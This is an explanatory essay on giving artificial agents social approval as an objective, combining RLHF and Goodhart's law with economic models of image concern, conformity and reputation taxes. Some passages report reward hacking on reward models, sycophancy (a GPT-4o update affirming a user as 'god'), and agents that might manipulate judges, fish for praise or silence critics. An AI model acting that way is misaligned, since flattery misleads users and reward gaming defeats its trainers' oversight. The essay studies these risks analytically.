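# Social approval as an objective for artificial agents, and the risks of maximising it

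## What does it mean to give an artificial agent social approval as its objective?

Social approval is other people's or agents' favourable judgement of an agent, its actions or their results. People often seek it, and programmers can make software seek it too, either by writing approval into the quantity that a program maximises or by training the program on people's ratings of what it does, as chatbot companies do on a large scale. Economists also model people who care what others think of them, and computer scientists simulate artificial agents that reward and punish one another. Two risks are common to this work. What people approve of can differ from what is good for them or for the agent seeking their approval, and an agent that pursues approval hard enough may find it easier to manipulate its judges than to earn their approval.

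### Agents, rewards and measures

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. This is useful for a pedestrian waiting to cross a road but rarely for a rock, and a robot can be an agent while it is working but not after it is scrapped. One way to express a goal is as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers, much as a house-hunter might score flats out of ten and take the highest. Real preferences do not always fit such a function, because an agent may be unable to rank some outcomes against each other, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

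In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after acting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. After many attempts it settles on a rule, called its policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". Nobody can write such a simple reward for good advice, so chatbot developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's score then serves as the chatbot's reward.

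A predicted rating is a measure of quality, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A school judged by its exam results, for example, will drill pupils in old papers, and the results will then be a worse measure of what the pupils know. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same pattern in the training of language models. Early on, scores and real quality rise together. Further training pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's own data, where its predictions are poor and surface features such as length or an authoritative tone determine the score. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary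 overfitting, in which a program memorises its examples, because here the program really does improve at what is being measured, but the measure was an imperfect match for quality from the start.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out results in which the amount of damage depends on the score's errors in extreme cases. If most of the highest-scoring answers got their scores by being excellent, further optimisation keeps helping. If most got them through large errors in the score, further optimisation achieves nothing, and in the worst case it makes the chosen answers worse.

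### Four choices inside the word "approval"

Suppose a user is about to leave her job and put her savings into a café. She shows an assistant her plan and asks what it thinks. The plan leaves out staff wages, and once they are included, the café loses money every month. An approval-seeking assistant's response depends on four things that the word "approval" does not specify.

One question is whose approval counts. If only the user's does, and she is visibly excited about her plan, praise will probably score best. Her husband, who would have to co-sign the loan, would rather hear about the wages. Korinek and Balwit make a related distinction between direct alignment, in which a system serves its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects.

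Majority preferences among raters can be incoherent. Suppose three raters rank three replies: encourage her, warn her, or refer her to an accountant. The first rater prefers them in that order. The second prefers warning, then referring, then encouraging. The third prefers referring, then encouraging, then warning. Two of the three prefer encouraging to warning, two prefer warning to referring, and two prefer referring to encouraging, so each reply loses to another in a majority vote. Condorcet noticed the problem in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved in his doctoral thesis that the only general method of combining preferences that avoids this kind of trouble is to let one person decide. Korinek and Balwit would settle for the partial ranking on which nearly everyone agrees, and they expect larger groups to agree on less. In this case, nearly everyone would agree that the assistant should not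 vouch for the café's arithmetic, but they would disagree about how hard to press the point.

The approvers can also be other artificial agents. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), simulated agents learn what their group disapproves of, avoid it, and punish it in others. An assistant that joined a team of such agents to assemble the loan application would learn to raise or withhold objections depending on what the rest of the team punished.

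An approver can judge an assistant's reply, the reply's consequences, or the assistant's character. A user may dislike a warning that she could lose her savings, yet be glad two years later that she kept them. Or she may judge the assistant as she would a friend, and forgive its bluntness because she thinks it is honest. The standard method of training on human ratings uses approval of the reply. As Lambert explains, the score applies to a whole answer, with no further steps after it, so raters judge the reply before it has had any results. Paul Christiano's proposed approval-directed agent also relies on approval of actions, but it chooses the action its overseer would rate highest on reflection.

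Approval also depends on when it is given. The user would give the praise five stars tonight, but not after a year of losses. *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on immediate ratings with models trained on ratings given in simulated hindsight, after the evaluator had seen a projection of what followed. The models trained on immediate ratings scored higher on immediate satisfaction, while the hindsight models scored higher on the later rating and on the true utility of the advice to the user, with markedly less regret. Because the hindsight was simulated, the result depends on how well somebody can foresee consequences, which is harder for a real café than for a test scenario. Preferences also change by themselves, and Lambert notes that raters' preferences can shift over a long run of labelling. Approval on reflection is even further removed from an immediate rating. Korinek and Balwit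 cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of it, which is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can collect that rating, so a person or a program has to estimate it.

The last choice is between approval that a person feels, approval that she reports, and approval that a program predicts. People often express approval and disapproval indirectly. In the examples of *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), Alice openly sanctions a character called Becka for going out with symptoms of illness, Charlie sends Becka a direct message, and David turns cold towards her. A system that counted only explicit ratings would miss David's disapproval. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines sanctions as utterances or actions that convey approval or disapproval, and holds that convention decides which ones count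 in each context. For example, "That's a brave plan" can be a compliment in some offices and a warning in others.

Developers can fairly easily collect reports of approval, such as a thumb up or down, a mark from one to five, or a choice between two answers. The café owner may press thumbs up out of politeness even though something about the numbers bothers her. Lambert points out that a choice between two answers shows only which is better. If both replies praise the plan, the rater has no way to ask for the one about wages. Using a reward model to predict approval adds another step between the score and the user's opinion. The model has no ratings from this user, and it scores the reply by its similarity to replies that earlier raters preferred. An assistant that maximises the score will write for those raters, whatever the café owner would have thought of the reply.

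### Goal, training signal or evidence

An agent has approval as its *goal* when it chooses its actions by working out what will win approval. Suppose a user asks an assistant with this goal about a plan that has a problem with wages. The assistant uses what it knows about her to decide what to say. If she wants praise, it praises the plan, and if she is known to respect candour, it mentions the wages. Its advice on the same plan would change if it were seeking approval from someone with different preferences.

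When approval is used as a *training signal*, the ratings adjust the program during training, and afterwards the program can run without them. Reward shaped the rule that Lambert's thermostat learned, for example, but the rule refers only to the temperature and the heater. Similarly, a language model trained on ratings could end up with a habit of giving careful advice, a habit of pleasing people, or an actual aim of scoring well. If all of these would produce the same answers, the ratings cannot show which one the model has learned.

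Approval can also serve as *evidence* about what is good. The user's delight is decent evidence that she wants to run her own business, but poor evidence that the plan is financially viable, since she has overlooked the wages herself. An agent that treats approval as evidence can weigh it against the arithmetic. It also has no reason to produce approval artificially, because that approval would not be evidence of what is good.

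In real systems, developers collect ratings as evidence of quality and then also use them as a training signal. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting model has approval as its goal, since this can't be inferred from the method's name.

### Whose welfare is at stake

The agent may also have a payoff that is separate from anyone's approval. In a simulation this is usually points. For an assistant it could be any other score that its designers supply, such as the number of tasks it finishes. This payoff can be called the agent's welfare without assuming that the agent feels anything. An agent that gives up payoff to keep others' approval can end up worse off by this measure.

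People can approve of things that harm their own interests. The user who enjoys the praise may lose her savings. The guidelines of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already called for a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. Even so, an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model led the model to affirm a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet", which Lambert cites as a case of sycophancy. Bad advice also harms people who never rate anything, such as the husband, the bank and the café's future staff. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities.

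Some models assume that welfare depends on approval. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a user whose values are closer to the surrounding norms gets more utility, which can represent happiness or success in coordinating with others. The combined utility of the user and assistant is a weighted average of their individual utilities. This model describes people who are trying to fit in reasonably well, but it is less suited to people who do well by ignoring the norms around them.

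*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) distinguishes cooperation from welfare, which it defines as a population's total payoff minus what an institution spends on incentives. The institution rewards cooperators or punishes defectors in games where helping others reduces the helper's own payoff. The incentives that promote cooperation most effectively, or with the least spending, differ systematically from those that maximise welfare. Sometimes welfare is highest with no incentive at all, so increasing cooperation can reduce welfare.

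### The case for approval as an objective

The main attraction of approval is that nobody has to list human values in advance. Incomplete lists fail badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) recounts a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who modelled human value as a set of attributes and found conditions under which any objective that omits one of them is catastrophic. An assistant told to maximise the café's sales, but not to keep the owner solvent, is a small version of the problem. Designers can use approval instead of a list because people who could not define good advice can usually pick the better of two pieces of advice. Lambert gives this as a core reason why ratings work as well as they do.

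Janhonen (2023), in *Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition*, argues for making social approval an objective for robots and on-screen characters that work among people. Children respond to an approving or forbidding voice long before they can follow a moral argument, and Janhonen proposes a similar route for machines. The machine needs to be able to read approval and disapproval in faces, voices and gestures, and it needs a goal system that those signals directly influence. It then learns which acts draw disapproval in which settings and avoids them in advance. Because the signals come from the people around it, the machine can learn local norms that no central list would contain and follow them as they change. Janhonen contrasts this with a project in which Khan and colleagues surveyed a group of Pakistanis about hypothetical acts of a peacekeeping robot and used the answers to calibrate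 its model of their culture. No survey can cover every norm in every situation, so Janhonen would have the machine read reactions directly.

The article alternates between two designs with different dangers. In the first, minimising disapproval is built deep into the machine's goals. In the second, which borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Janhonen suggests that the machine treat each observed approval as a hypothesis about what is truly good, which it can revise as evidence accumulates. The worst problems Janhonen raises belong mostly to the first design. A machine that yields to every signal gives a single user too much power, so the expected disapproval of the wider society, an "invisible audience", should outweigh the reactions of the person in the room. A robot strong enough to flip a car cannot learn non-violence by trial and error and needs fixed prohibitions from its first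 day. A machine can also reduce the disapproval it meets by avoiding people, fishing for praise or silencing critics. Janhonen proposes that the machine internalise the norms, so that these tricks themselves count as violations. The article is a conceptual proposal with no working system behind it, and this solution depends mostly on what it means for a machine to "internalise" a norm.

The argument against incomplete lists also applies to approval. People approve of what they notice, so the user's approval of her plan doesn't account for the wages, just as a bad specification wouldn't. Unlike a fixed list, approval can change as she learns more. When the first payroll falls due, she will think differently about the advice she liked. An agent benefits from that correction only if somebody asks her again, which doesn't happen when training collects only one rating at the end of each answer.

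## How is approval written into a utility function?

Philosophers treated the wish for approval as a motive long before economists wrote utility functions. In the early eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville's *The Fable of the Bees* proposed that vices such as vanity and greed benefit the public, which caused the controversy over the book, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville (1670—1733)*. Thomas Hobbes had explained social order by fear, but Mandeville explained it by pride, as *Self-Interest and Social Order in Classical Liberalism* recounts. In his account, moralists told people that it was glorious to conquer their impulses and scandalous not to try, and people restrained themselves for the glory, which was still a selfish motive.

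Adam Smith rejected Mandeville's doctrine, but approval is just as central to his own account. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he described people judging their conduct as an imagined impartial spectator would. Offer (2012) argues in *Self-interest, Sympathy and the Invisible Hand* that people in Smith's account are motivated by the approval of others rather than sympathy for them, and that this approval needs to be authenticated. Smith also distinguished the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it, a distinction that a simple utility function omits.

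Krüger Ruiz (2020), in *The Self According to Others*, draws on both men for a utility function in which people pursue social approval alongside their material interests. The simplest version is the composite utility function U = m + ws, where m is the person's material payoff, s is the social approval they receive and w is the weight they put on it. Suppose that clearing snow from a shared path takes a man 3 units of effort and saves him 1 unit of trouble, so that m is −2. If his neighbours' thanks are worth 4, he clears the path whenever w is above 0.5.

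Krüger Ruiz uses the approbation term, ws, to explain why people contribute to common projects without being paid. For this explanation, he explicitly assumes that social norms represent common interests. But if neighbours disapprove of anyone who reports a dangerous boiler to the landlord, the term ws will be higher for a tenant who keeps quiet.

### Approval as an inference about character

In the snow example, the thanks are worth 4 only because somebody wrote down a 4. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, derive the amount of approval from what onlookers can work out about a person. They consider a large population in which each person either does a good deed (a = 1) or does not (a = 0). The deed could be voting, helping a colleague or refraining from pollution. Each person's utility is

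U = (ve − c + y)a + εā + μ(E(v | a, y) − v̄)

The first bracket contains her reasons for acting that don't depend on onlookers. Her general concern for others is v, which only she knows. The factor e turns this concern into motivation for the particular deed. It equals γε + 1 − γ, where ε is the deed's benefit to other people and γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, people care about consequences, so saving lives in an epidemic motivates them more than recycling does. When γ is 0, e equals 1, and they get the same "warm glow" however much good the deed does. The time or effort the deed takes is c, and y is any payment for doing it or any fine she avoids.

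The next term, εā, is the benefit she gets from everyone's good deeds, where ā is the share of people who contribute. One person in a large population hardly changes ā, so this term affects how well off she is but not what she chooses.

The last term is her image concern. Onlookers cannot see v, so they estimate it from whether she did the deed and what it paid. This estimate is written E(v | a, y). Subtracting the population average v̄ makes her standing relative, so gains and losses in image cancel out across the population. The weight μ, the same for everybody, measures how much she cares about her image. She may enjoy esteem for its own sake, or she may expect it to help her find a job, a friend or a partner. Bénabou and Tirole also let the term represent self-image, where people judge their own character by remembering what they did.

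Doing the deed improves everyone's image by the same amount, so only v separates those who do it from those who do not. People with v above some cutoff t contribute and people below it abstain. The average v among contributors is the honour that the deed confers, and the average among abstainers is the stigma of not doing it. A person exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, which gives

te − c + y + μ(honour − stigma) = 0

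The cutoff depends on the gap between honour and stigma. That gap depends on who contributes, which the cutoff determines. In equilibrium, people's choices produce the cutoff they expect.

Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the deed costs 0.8, nobody pays for it and e is 1. If the cutoff is t, contributors have an average v of (1 + t)/2 and abstainers an average of t/2. The difference is always 0.5, so t = 0.8 − μ/2.

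| Weight on image (μ) | Cutoff | Share who contribute | Honour | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

When the weight μ is 0.6, everyone with v between 0.5 and 0.8 contributes only because of what others will think, and they make up three-fifths of the contributors. A payment of 0.3 would bring in the same people if nobody cared about image. Once μ reaches 1.6, everyone contributes, so onlookers learn nothing about a person's character from seeing them contribute.

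### When does social pressure grow or fade?

The gap is constant only because v is spread evenly. If most people are instead moderately generous, so that the distribution of v forms a triangle between 0 and 1 with its peak at 0.5, the gap between honour and stigma depends on how many people contribute. It is 0.33 when half the population contributes. It rises to 0.44 when 98% contribute, because the few abstainers have an average v of only 0.07 and look very bad. It is also 0.44 when only 2% contribute, because the few contributors look very good.

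Bénabou and Tirole call acts "respectable" when nearly everyone does them, such as treating one's family decently, and "admirable" when hardly anyone does, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Social pressure is weakest for "modal" acts, which fall in between, because both choices are common and onlookers learn little from either. This pattern holds when the distribution of v has a single peak.

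As a respectable deed becomes more common, the remaining abstainers look worse and the pressure on them rises, so a small payment can have a large effect. An admirable deed loses some of its distinction as more people do it, and the pressure falls. Bénabou and Tirole capture both cases in a social multiplier, 1/(e + Δ′), where Δ′ is the change in reputational pressure as the cutoff rises. Δ′ is negative for respectable deeds, which makes the multiplier larger, and positive for admirable ones. If the weight on image is large enough, the same population can settle stably at either high or low participation.

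Besley, Jensen and Persson studied tax evasion in British local councils between 1980 and 2009. Evasion rose from about 3% to about 15% when the government replaced the local property tax with an unpopular poll tax from 1990 to 1993. The government then brought back a property tax, but evasion was still above its original level in 2009. Evasion also stayed higher in councils where more people had evaded the poll tax. This fits a model in which evading taxes is less shameful when more people do it. But some people may just have learned how to evade tax, so the study doesn't show that concern for social image was the cause.

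A more specific prediction is that people respond more strongly to incentives where compliance with a norm is already high. Jia and Persson looked at Chinese couples with a Han father and a mother from an ethnic minority, who by custom registered their children as Han. When the government introduced benefits for minority children, the share of couples breaking with the custom rose most where the custom had been strongest.

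People can respond to approval only as they perceive it, and they often misperceive it. Bénabou and Tirole describe work by Prentice and Miller in which students overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. In an experiment, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that Saudi men greatly underestimated how many men in their own social network approved of wives working outside the home. After learning the true figure, more of them allowed their own wives to do so. Their values need not have changed, because the disapproval they had been complying with was largely imaginary.

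Giving everyone the same weight μ on approval is a simplification, and there is evidence against it. *Who Cares about Social Image?* (2018) reports an experiment on how much extra people would pay for fair trade chocolate. Participants who had chosen a conventional bar before the experiment paid a higher premium in public than in private, but being watched made no difference among those who had chosen fair trade. A model fits these results if the people with the weakest intrinsic preference care most about approval. Onlookers should then be more cautious about inferring good character from a public purchase.

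### When payment makes motives doubtful

The worked example assumes that everybody values money equally, so a payment of y lowers the cutoff by y and always increases the number of good deeds. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) presents a richer model in which people differ both in generosity and in how much they value money, and payment can reduce the total good that people do.

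Let g be a person's generosity and m her taste for money. She chooses how much to contribute, a, so as to maximise

(g + my)a − C(a) + μ₁E(g | a, y) − μ₂E(m | a, y)

Here C(a) is the cost of contributing, μ₁ is the weight she puts on looking generous, and μ₂ is the weight she puts on not looking greedy. Both weights grow with how many people hear of the act and how long they remember it.

When contributions are unpaid, onlookers can infer a lot about a person's generosity from her contribution, but nothing about her taste for money. Once payment starts, some people contribute for the money. These newcomers are less generous on average than the earlier contributors, and greedier than the people who still abstain. Onlookers cannot tell the newcomers from the earlier contributors, so they give every contributor less credit for generosity. Some of the generous people who had been contributing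 partly for that credit then stop. Psychologists call the underlying doubt about motives the overjustification effect, and economists call the loss of earlier contributions crowding out. Total contributions fall if those who stop would have given more than the newcomers do.

Bénabou and Tirole solve the model for normally distributed preferences and a cost of ka²/2 for contributing a. If generosity and taste for money are unrelated, a payment rate of y multiplies the credit for looking generous by 1/(1 + θ²y²), where θ is the spread of people's taste for money divided by the spread of their generosity. In one illustration, they set k at 1, average generosity at 4, average taste for money at 3 and θ at 0.2, with no concern about looking greedy. When the weight on looking generous is 44, the average contribution is 48 without payment. It drops to 41 at a payment rate of 5 and about 40 at a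 rate of 7, and returns to 48 only when the rate is nearly 13. A sponsor who tried only rates between 2 and 12 would conclude that payment reduces contributions. With these numbers, raising the payment can reduce contributions only if the weight on looking generous is above about 23.

Very small payments can also reduce contributions if people dislike looking greedy. At a payment of zero, the slope of the average contribution is the average taste for money divided by k, minus μ₂θ² (again assuming that generosity and taste for money are unrelated). If k, the average taste for money and μ₂ are all 1 and θ is 2, the slope is 1 − 4 = −3, so the first small payment sharply reduces contributions. This happens when onlookers know much less about people's taste for money than about their generosity, because they then learn a lot from seeing someone take the payment.

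A blood donation experiment by Mellström and Johannesson with 238 people gave similar results. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men were willing to join a donor programme. When the experimenters offered about $7, the men's figure rose to 37%, which was not a statistically significant increase, while the women's fell to 30%. When participants could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% of the women and 33% of the men were willing. Bénabou and Tirole can explain these results if women have more reason than men to want to appear caring, to others or to themselves. This is an extra assumption about the participants. A simpler one, that women are more generous on average, would explain only the difference without payment. Bénabou and Tirole also point to ample evidence that incentives work, for instance in workplaces, so whether crowding out occurs depends on the setting.

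Public praise has the same problem, because if some people crave attention more than others, onlookers start to suspect that a highly visible good deed was done for show. Bénabou and Tirole note that typically fewer than 1% of donations are anonymous, yet people widely consider these the most admirable. But hiding a good deed can remove the motive for doing it. Postal voting in Switzerland made voting easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Patricia Funk found that overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell.

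A sponsor who understands this has a reason to hide what it pays. In an earlier draft, Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2005), sponsors want to announce low rewards publicly, so that contributors look well motivated, and then profit from paying more in private. Contributors who expect this will not simply believe the announcement.

### Esteem for being in the middle

In Bénabou and Tirole's models, a person wants to seem as generous as possible. In Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), people also care about what others infer about their dispositions, but the most esteemed disposition is a mainstream one. People behave differently from one another when status matters little compared with their own tastes, but when it matters enough, many follow a single rigid standard despite their different tastes.

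*Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs* (Patel and Cartwright, 2009) works through a special case in which each worker has an ideal working day of between 0 and 20 hours. If he works more or less than his ideal, his utility falls by the square of the difference. His colleagues can see his hours but not his ideal. They most respect someone whose ideal is 10 hours, since they consider a person with a lower ideal lazy and suspect one with a higher ideal of neglecting his family. Lost esteem lowers his utility further, by the square of the difference between 10 and the ideal they attribute to him, multiplied by the weight he puts on esteem.

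With a weight of 0.25, workers with different ideals work different hours. A man whose ideal is 5 works 6.5, and his colleagues correctly infer that he would prefer 5. With a weight of 1.25, everyone whose ideal is 2 or more works exactly 10.5 hours, so their colleagues can infer only that their ideals are between 2 and 20. The norm also differs from the 10 hours that workers most respect, and the same preferences could produce other norms. The model can therefore account for customs that most people would rather change, but it cannot predict which custom a group will have.

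The norm depends on how colleagues interpret departures from it. Nobody works 9 hours in this equilibrium, so colleagues can't use the rules of probability to infer the preferences of a man who does. If they assumed he liked working 9 hours, he would lose very little esteem. For the norm to hold, they must assume he is much lazier than that, so that a small departure causes a large drop in esteem. Some older models assumed this drop. In Bernheim's model, it results from people's inferences, even though esteem changes smoothly with a person's perceived disposition.

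Patel and Cartwright doubt that real observers reason this way. People often attribute others' behaviour to their preferences and overlook social pressure, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A naive observer who sees a man working 10.5 hours concludes that 10.5 hours is his ideal. If all observers were naive, workers with an esteem weight of 1.25 would work about 7.8 hours if their ideal was 5, and about 12.2 if it was 15. Everyone would move towards 10 hours, but workers with different ideals would still work different hours. Patel and Cartwright find that adding naive observers to a population makes shared norms less likely and narrows the range of possible norms.

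Pressure to conform can also build over time. Orzach (2024), in *Conformity Concerns*, studies people who decide in turn while learning about both the facts and their peers' preferences. Each public decision makes their beliefs about both more precise, which strengthens the wish to conform.

### Rewards and sanctions added directly to payoffs

A modeller can also leave out inference. In their 1995 article "A Grammar of Institutions", the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom represented a norm by adding rewards and penalties, which they called delta parameters, to the payoffs of a game. One is the reward for obeying a prescription such as "members must help to clean the ditch", and another is the penalty for breaking it. Either can come from outside, as other people's praise or blame, or from inside, as pride or guilt.

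Suppose two farmers share an irrigation ditch. If both clean it, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans it, he gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each farmer gains 1 by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so neither cleans the ditch. Now suppose the neighbours' approval adds 0.5 to a farmer's utility if he cleans, and their disapproval subtracts 0.7 if he doesn't. If the other farmer cleans, he gets 3.5 by cleaning and 3.3 by not cleaning. If the other doesn't, he gets 0.5 by cleaning and 0.3 by not cleaning. Both now clean the ditch, because the effects of approval and disapproval add up to 1.2, which is more than the 1 each would gain by not cleaning. If the effects were 0.4 and 0.5, they would add up to only 0.9, and neither farmer would clean.

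The sums are easy to program into a simulation. A sanction is an event with a size, and an agent can learn to avoid it without modelling what others think of its character. But the modeller has to choose the sizes. Praise for cleaning the ditch is worth 0.5 whether one farmer in a hundred does it or ninety-nine do, unless the modeller adds a rule that makes it vary. A payment from the water board would add to the 0.5, so this form cannot produce crowding out by itself. It also does not explain why the neighbours scold anybody. If scolding takes time or makes enemies, they need a payoff for doing it, and the modeller has to choose that number too.

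### What a designer has to choose

These forms differ in where approval comes from. A designer who adds fixed amounts to payoffs assumes that approvers react to the act itself, and by a known amount. With an image term, approvers react to the character they infer from the act, so the designer has to specify what they can see, what they know about the agent's other incentives and how well they reason. With Bernheim's form, the designer also assumes that approvers respect the mainstream more than either extreme.

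An assistant that has read a café plan with no wages in it would respond differently depending on how approval is written into its utility function. Its designer could add 1 to its score for every thumbs up and subtract 1 for every thumbs down. This only requires counting thumbs, but the assistant would probably score highest by praising the plan.

With an image term, the designer has to pick the trait that the user should infer. If the trait is warmth, praising the plan is still the obvious way to earn points. If it is honesty, the result depends on what the user knows. A user who knows that the assistant earns points for pleasing her has little reason to take its compliments as a sign of honesty, just as onlookers give less credit to a paid blood donor. A warning about the wages would impress her more, because it puts those points at risk. A user who takes every reply at face value doesn't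 discount compliments in this way. A reward model is closer to this second user if it scores only the wording of the reply and has no information about the assistant's incentives.

If the approvers most respect an assistant that resembles other assistants, then assistants that care strongly about esteem could give the same reply even when their assessments of the plan are quite different. The user could ask five of them and learn no more than from one.

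The designer must also choose how much weight to give approval, and the effects may not grow in proportion to that weight. In Patel and Cartwright's workplace example, raising the weight from 0.25 to 1.25 replaces a wide range of working hours with a single norm for most workers. In Bénabou and Tirole's illustration, payment always helps when the weight on looking generous is 20, but some amounts do harm when it is 25. Testing an agent with a small weight may therefore reveal little about how it will behave with a larger one.

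## When does seeking approval leave the agent or its group worse off?

We can also use the worked example of the good deed to check whether image concern makes people better off. Generosity, v, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the deed costs 0.8. Raising the weight on image, μ, from 0 to 0.6 increases the share of people who contribute from 20% to 50%. The extra 30% would not have done the deed in private, and their contributions affect everyone's welfare, including their own.

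### Why image payoffs cancel out

Onlookers' estimates of v are right on average at any weight. At a weight of 0.6, they credit half the population with a v of 0.75 and the other half with 0.25, which averages 0.5, the true average of v. At 1.2, they credit 80% of people with 0.60 and 20% with 0.10, which also averages 0.5.

A person's image payoff is μ times the difference between her credit and the population average. When μ is 0.6, contributors gain 0.15 and abstainers lose 0.15, and the total is zero. Bénabou and Tirole call reputation a positional good because one person's standing can rise only if someone else's falls.

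Suppose that the people with v between 0.49 and 0.50, who make up 1% of the population, start to contribute. Each of them gains 0.297 by exchanging stigma for honour. But they are less generous than the existing contributors and more generous than the remaining abstainers, so the average v falls by 0.005 in both groups. At a weight of 0.6, everyone else loses 0.003. In a population of 100, the other 99 people lose a total of 0.297, which exactly cancels the new contributor's gain.

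### Who pays for the extra good deeds

Because image payoffs cancel out, the group's total welfare depends only on what people lose by doing the deeds and what the deeds are worth to the public. The new contributors have an average v of 0.65, so they lose an average of 0.15 on a deed that costs 0.8. They are 30% of the population, so the loss is 0.045 per head. Each deed is worth ε to the public, so the extra deeds add 0.3ε per head. The group gains if ε is above 0.15 and loses if it is below.

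Many more people lose out than the average suggests. Leaving aside the public benefit for now, everyone with a v below 0.65 is worse off than she would be if nobody cared about image. Someone with a v of 0.9 would have contributed anyway and now gains 0.15 in honour. Someone with a v of 0.55 loses 0.25 on the deed and gets back only 0.15 in honour, so she is 0.10 worse off, but she still contributes because the stigma of abstaining would leave her 0.15 worse off. Someone with a v of 0.3 abstains, as she always would have, and loses 0.15 because people now think less of her for it.

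Adding the public benefit gives everyone the same gain, which is 0.09 if ε is 0.3. At that value, average welfare rises by 0.045, but the 56% of people with v below 0.56 are still worse off. Abstainers break even only when ε reaches 0.5.

| Weight on image (μ) | Share who contribute | Direct loss per head | ε needed for the group to break even | Share worse off before the public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
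| 0.6 | 50% | 0.045 | 0.15 | 65% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 80% |

Doubling the weight doubles the number of new contributors but quadruples the direct loss, because each new contributor enjoys the deed less than the one before. At a weight of 1.6, everyone contributes, so contributing no longer earns honour. People with v above 0.8 are as well off as they would be if nobody cared about image, and everyone else is worse off. Nobody gains by stopping alone, because onlookers would assume a lone abstainer was the least generous person in the population.

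### Sacrifice, rivalry and useless deeds

The woman with a v of 0.55 gives up 0.25 of her payoff to keep other people's good opinion. If the deed is useful enough, the group is better off overall, which is why people value social pressure. The simpler utility function U = m + ws has the same trade-off. The man who clears snow from a shared path gives up 2 units of payoff for thanks worth 4. If his weight on approval were 2, he would give up as many as 8 units for the same thanks. The formula doesn't limit how much an agent will sacrifice, so a designer who wants a limit has to add one.

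In a contest for standing, the agent's gain is also other people's loss. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people who pay extra for "green" or fair trade products are partly buying a better image, and that the corresponding stigma falls on people who don't, who are typically poorer. The contest also favours good deeds that others can see. Bénabou and Tirole argue that too much money goes to hybrid cars and solar panels compared with housing insulation and efficient furnaces, and to fair trade coffee compared with food kitchens.

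The deed need not help anyone. Suppose a town expects handwritten thank-you notes, which the recipients throw away unread. Considerate people mind writing them less, so a note is evidence of a considerate writer, and half the town writes them. With ε at 0, the group loses the full 0.045 per person. This example assumes that people get some satisfaction from writing the notes, whatever their effect. If they cared only about consequences and knew that nobody read the notes, considerate people would have no more reason to write than anyone else, so a note would be poor evidence of character.

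### The reputation tax

The standard economic remedy for a deed that benefits other people is a subsidy equal to that benefit, called a Pigovian subsidy after the economist Arthur Pigou. Someone deciding whether to contribute then takes the public's gain into account as if it were her own. But if people care about image, this subsidy is too large. A person who is just persuaded to contribute already gains 0.3 in standing in the example, and this comes out of other people's standing. Bénabou and Tirole therefore subtract it. Their best incentive is

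y = ε − μ(honour − stigma)

which is ε − 0.3 in the example. They call the amount subtracted a reputation tax.

If ε is 0.5, the best subsidy is 0.2. If ε is 0.3, no subsidy is needed, because image concern alone motivates exactly the people whose contributions are worthwhile. If ε is 0.2, the group is better off with image concern than without it, but too many people contribute. A tax of 0.1 on the good deed would reduce participation from 50% to the best level, 40%. A tax of 0.3 on the useless thank-you notes would remove the image motive, and only the 20% who enjoy writing them would continue.

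For this reason, Bénabou and Tirole suggest making tax relief on donations less generous when the donation is more public. A donor whose name goes on a hospital wing has already received something for his money, and naming rights have fairly well-established prices. They also suggest that agencies rating companies on social responsibility could apply a "publicity discount".

The right deduction changes as an act becomes more common, because the gap between honour and stigma changes. With the triangular distribution described earlier and a weight of 0.6, the deduction is 0.20 when half the population contributes and about 0.26 when 2% or 98% do. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that the subsidy for a technology such as electric cars should first rise and then fall as costs come down and owning one goes from admirable to ordinary to expected.

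These calculations assume that the government can raise money for subsidies without damaging the economy. If taxation does cause damage, the government should pay smaller subsidies, and too few people will do the deeds that deserve them. Bénabou and Tirole note that the government would then welcome any other way of raising participation. Social pressure is one, and it looks cheap because the harm done by stigma never appears in the government's budget.

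### What did people pay to be seen, or not to be?

Setting a reputation tax requires knowing how much people value their image. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) measures this in money, using experiments on exercise and charitable effort. Public recognition encouraged the desired behaviour in every experiment. It also made high performers significantly better off and low performers significantly worse off.

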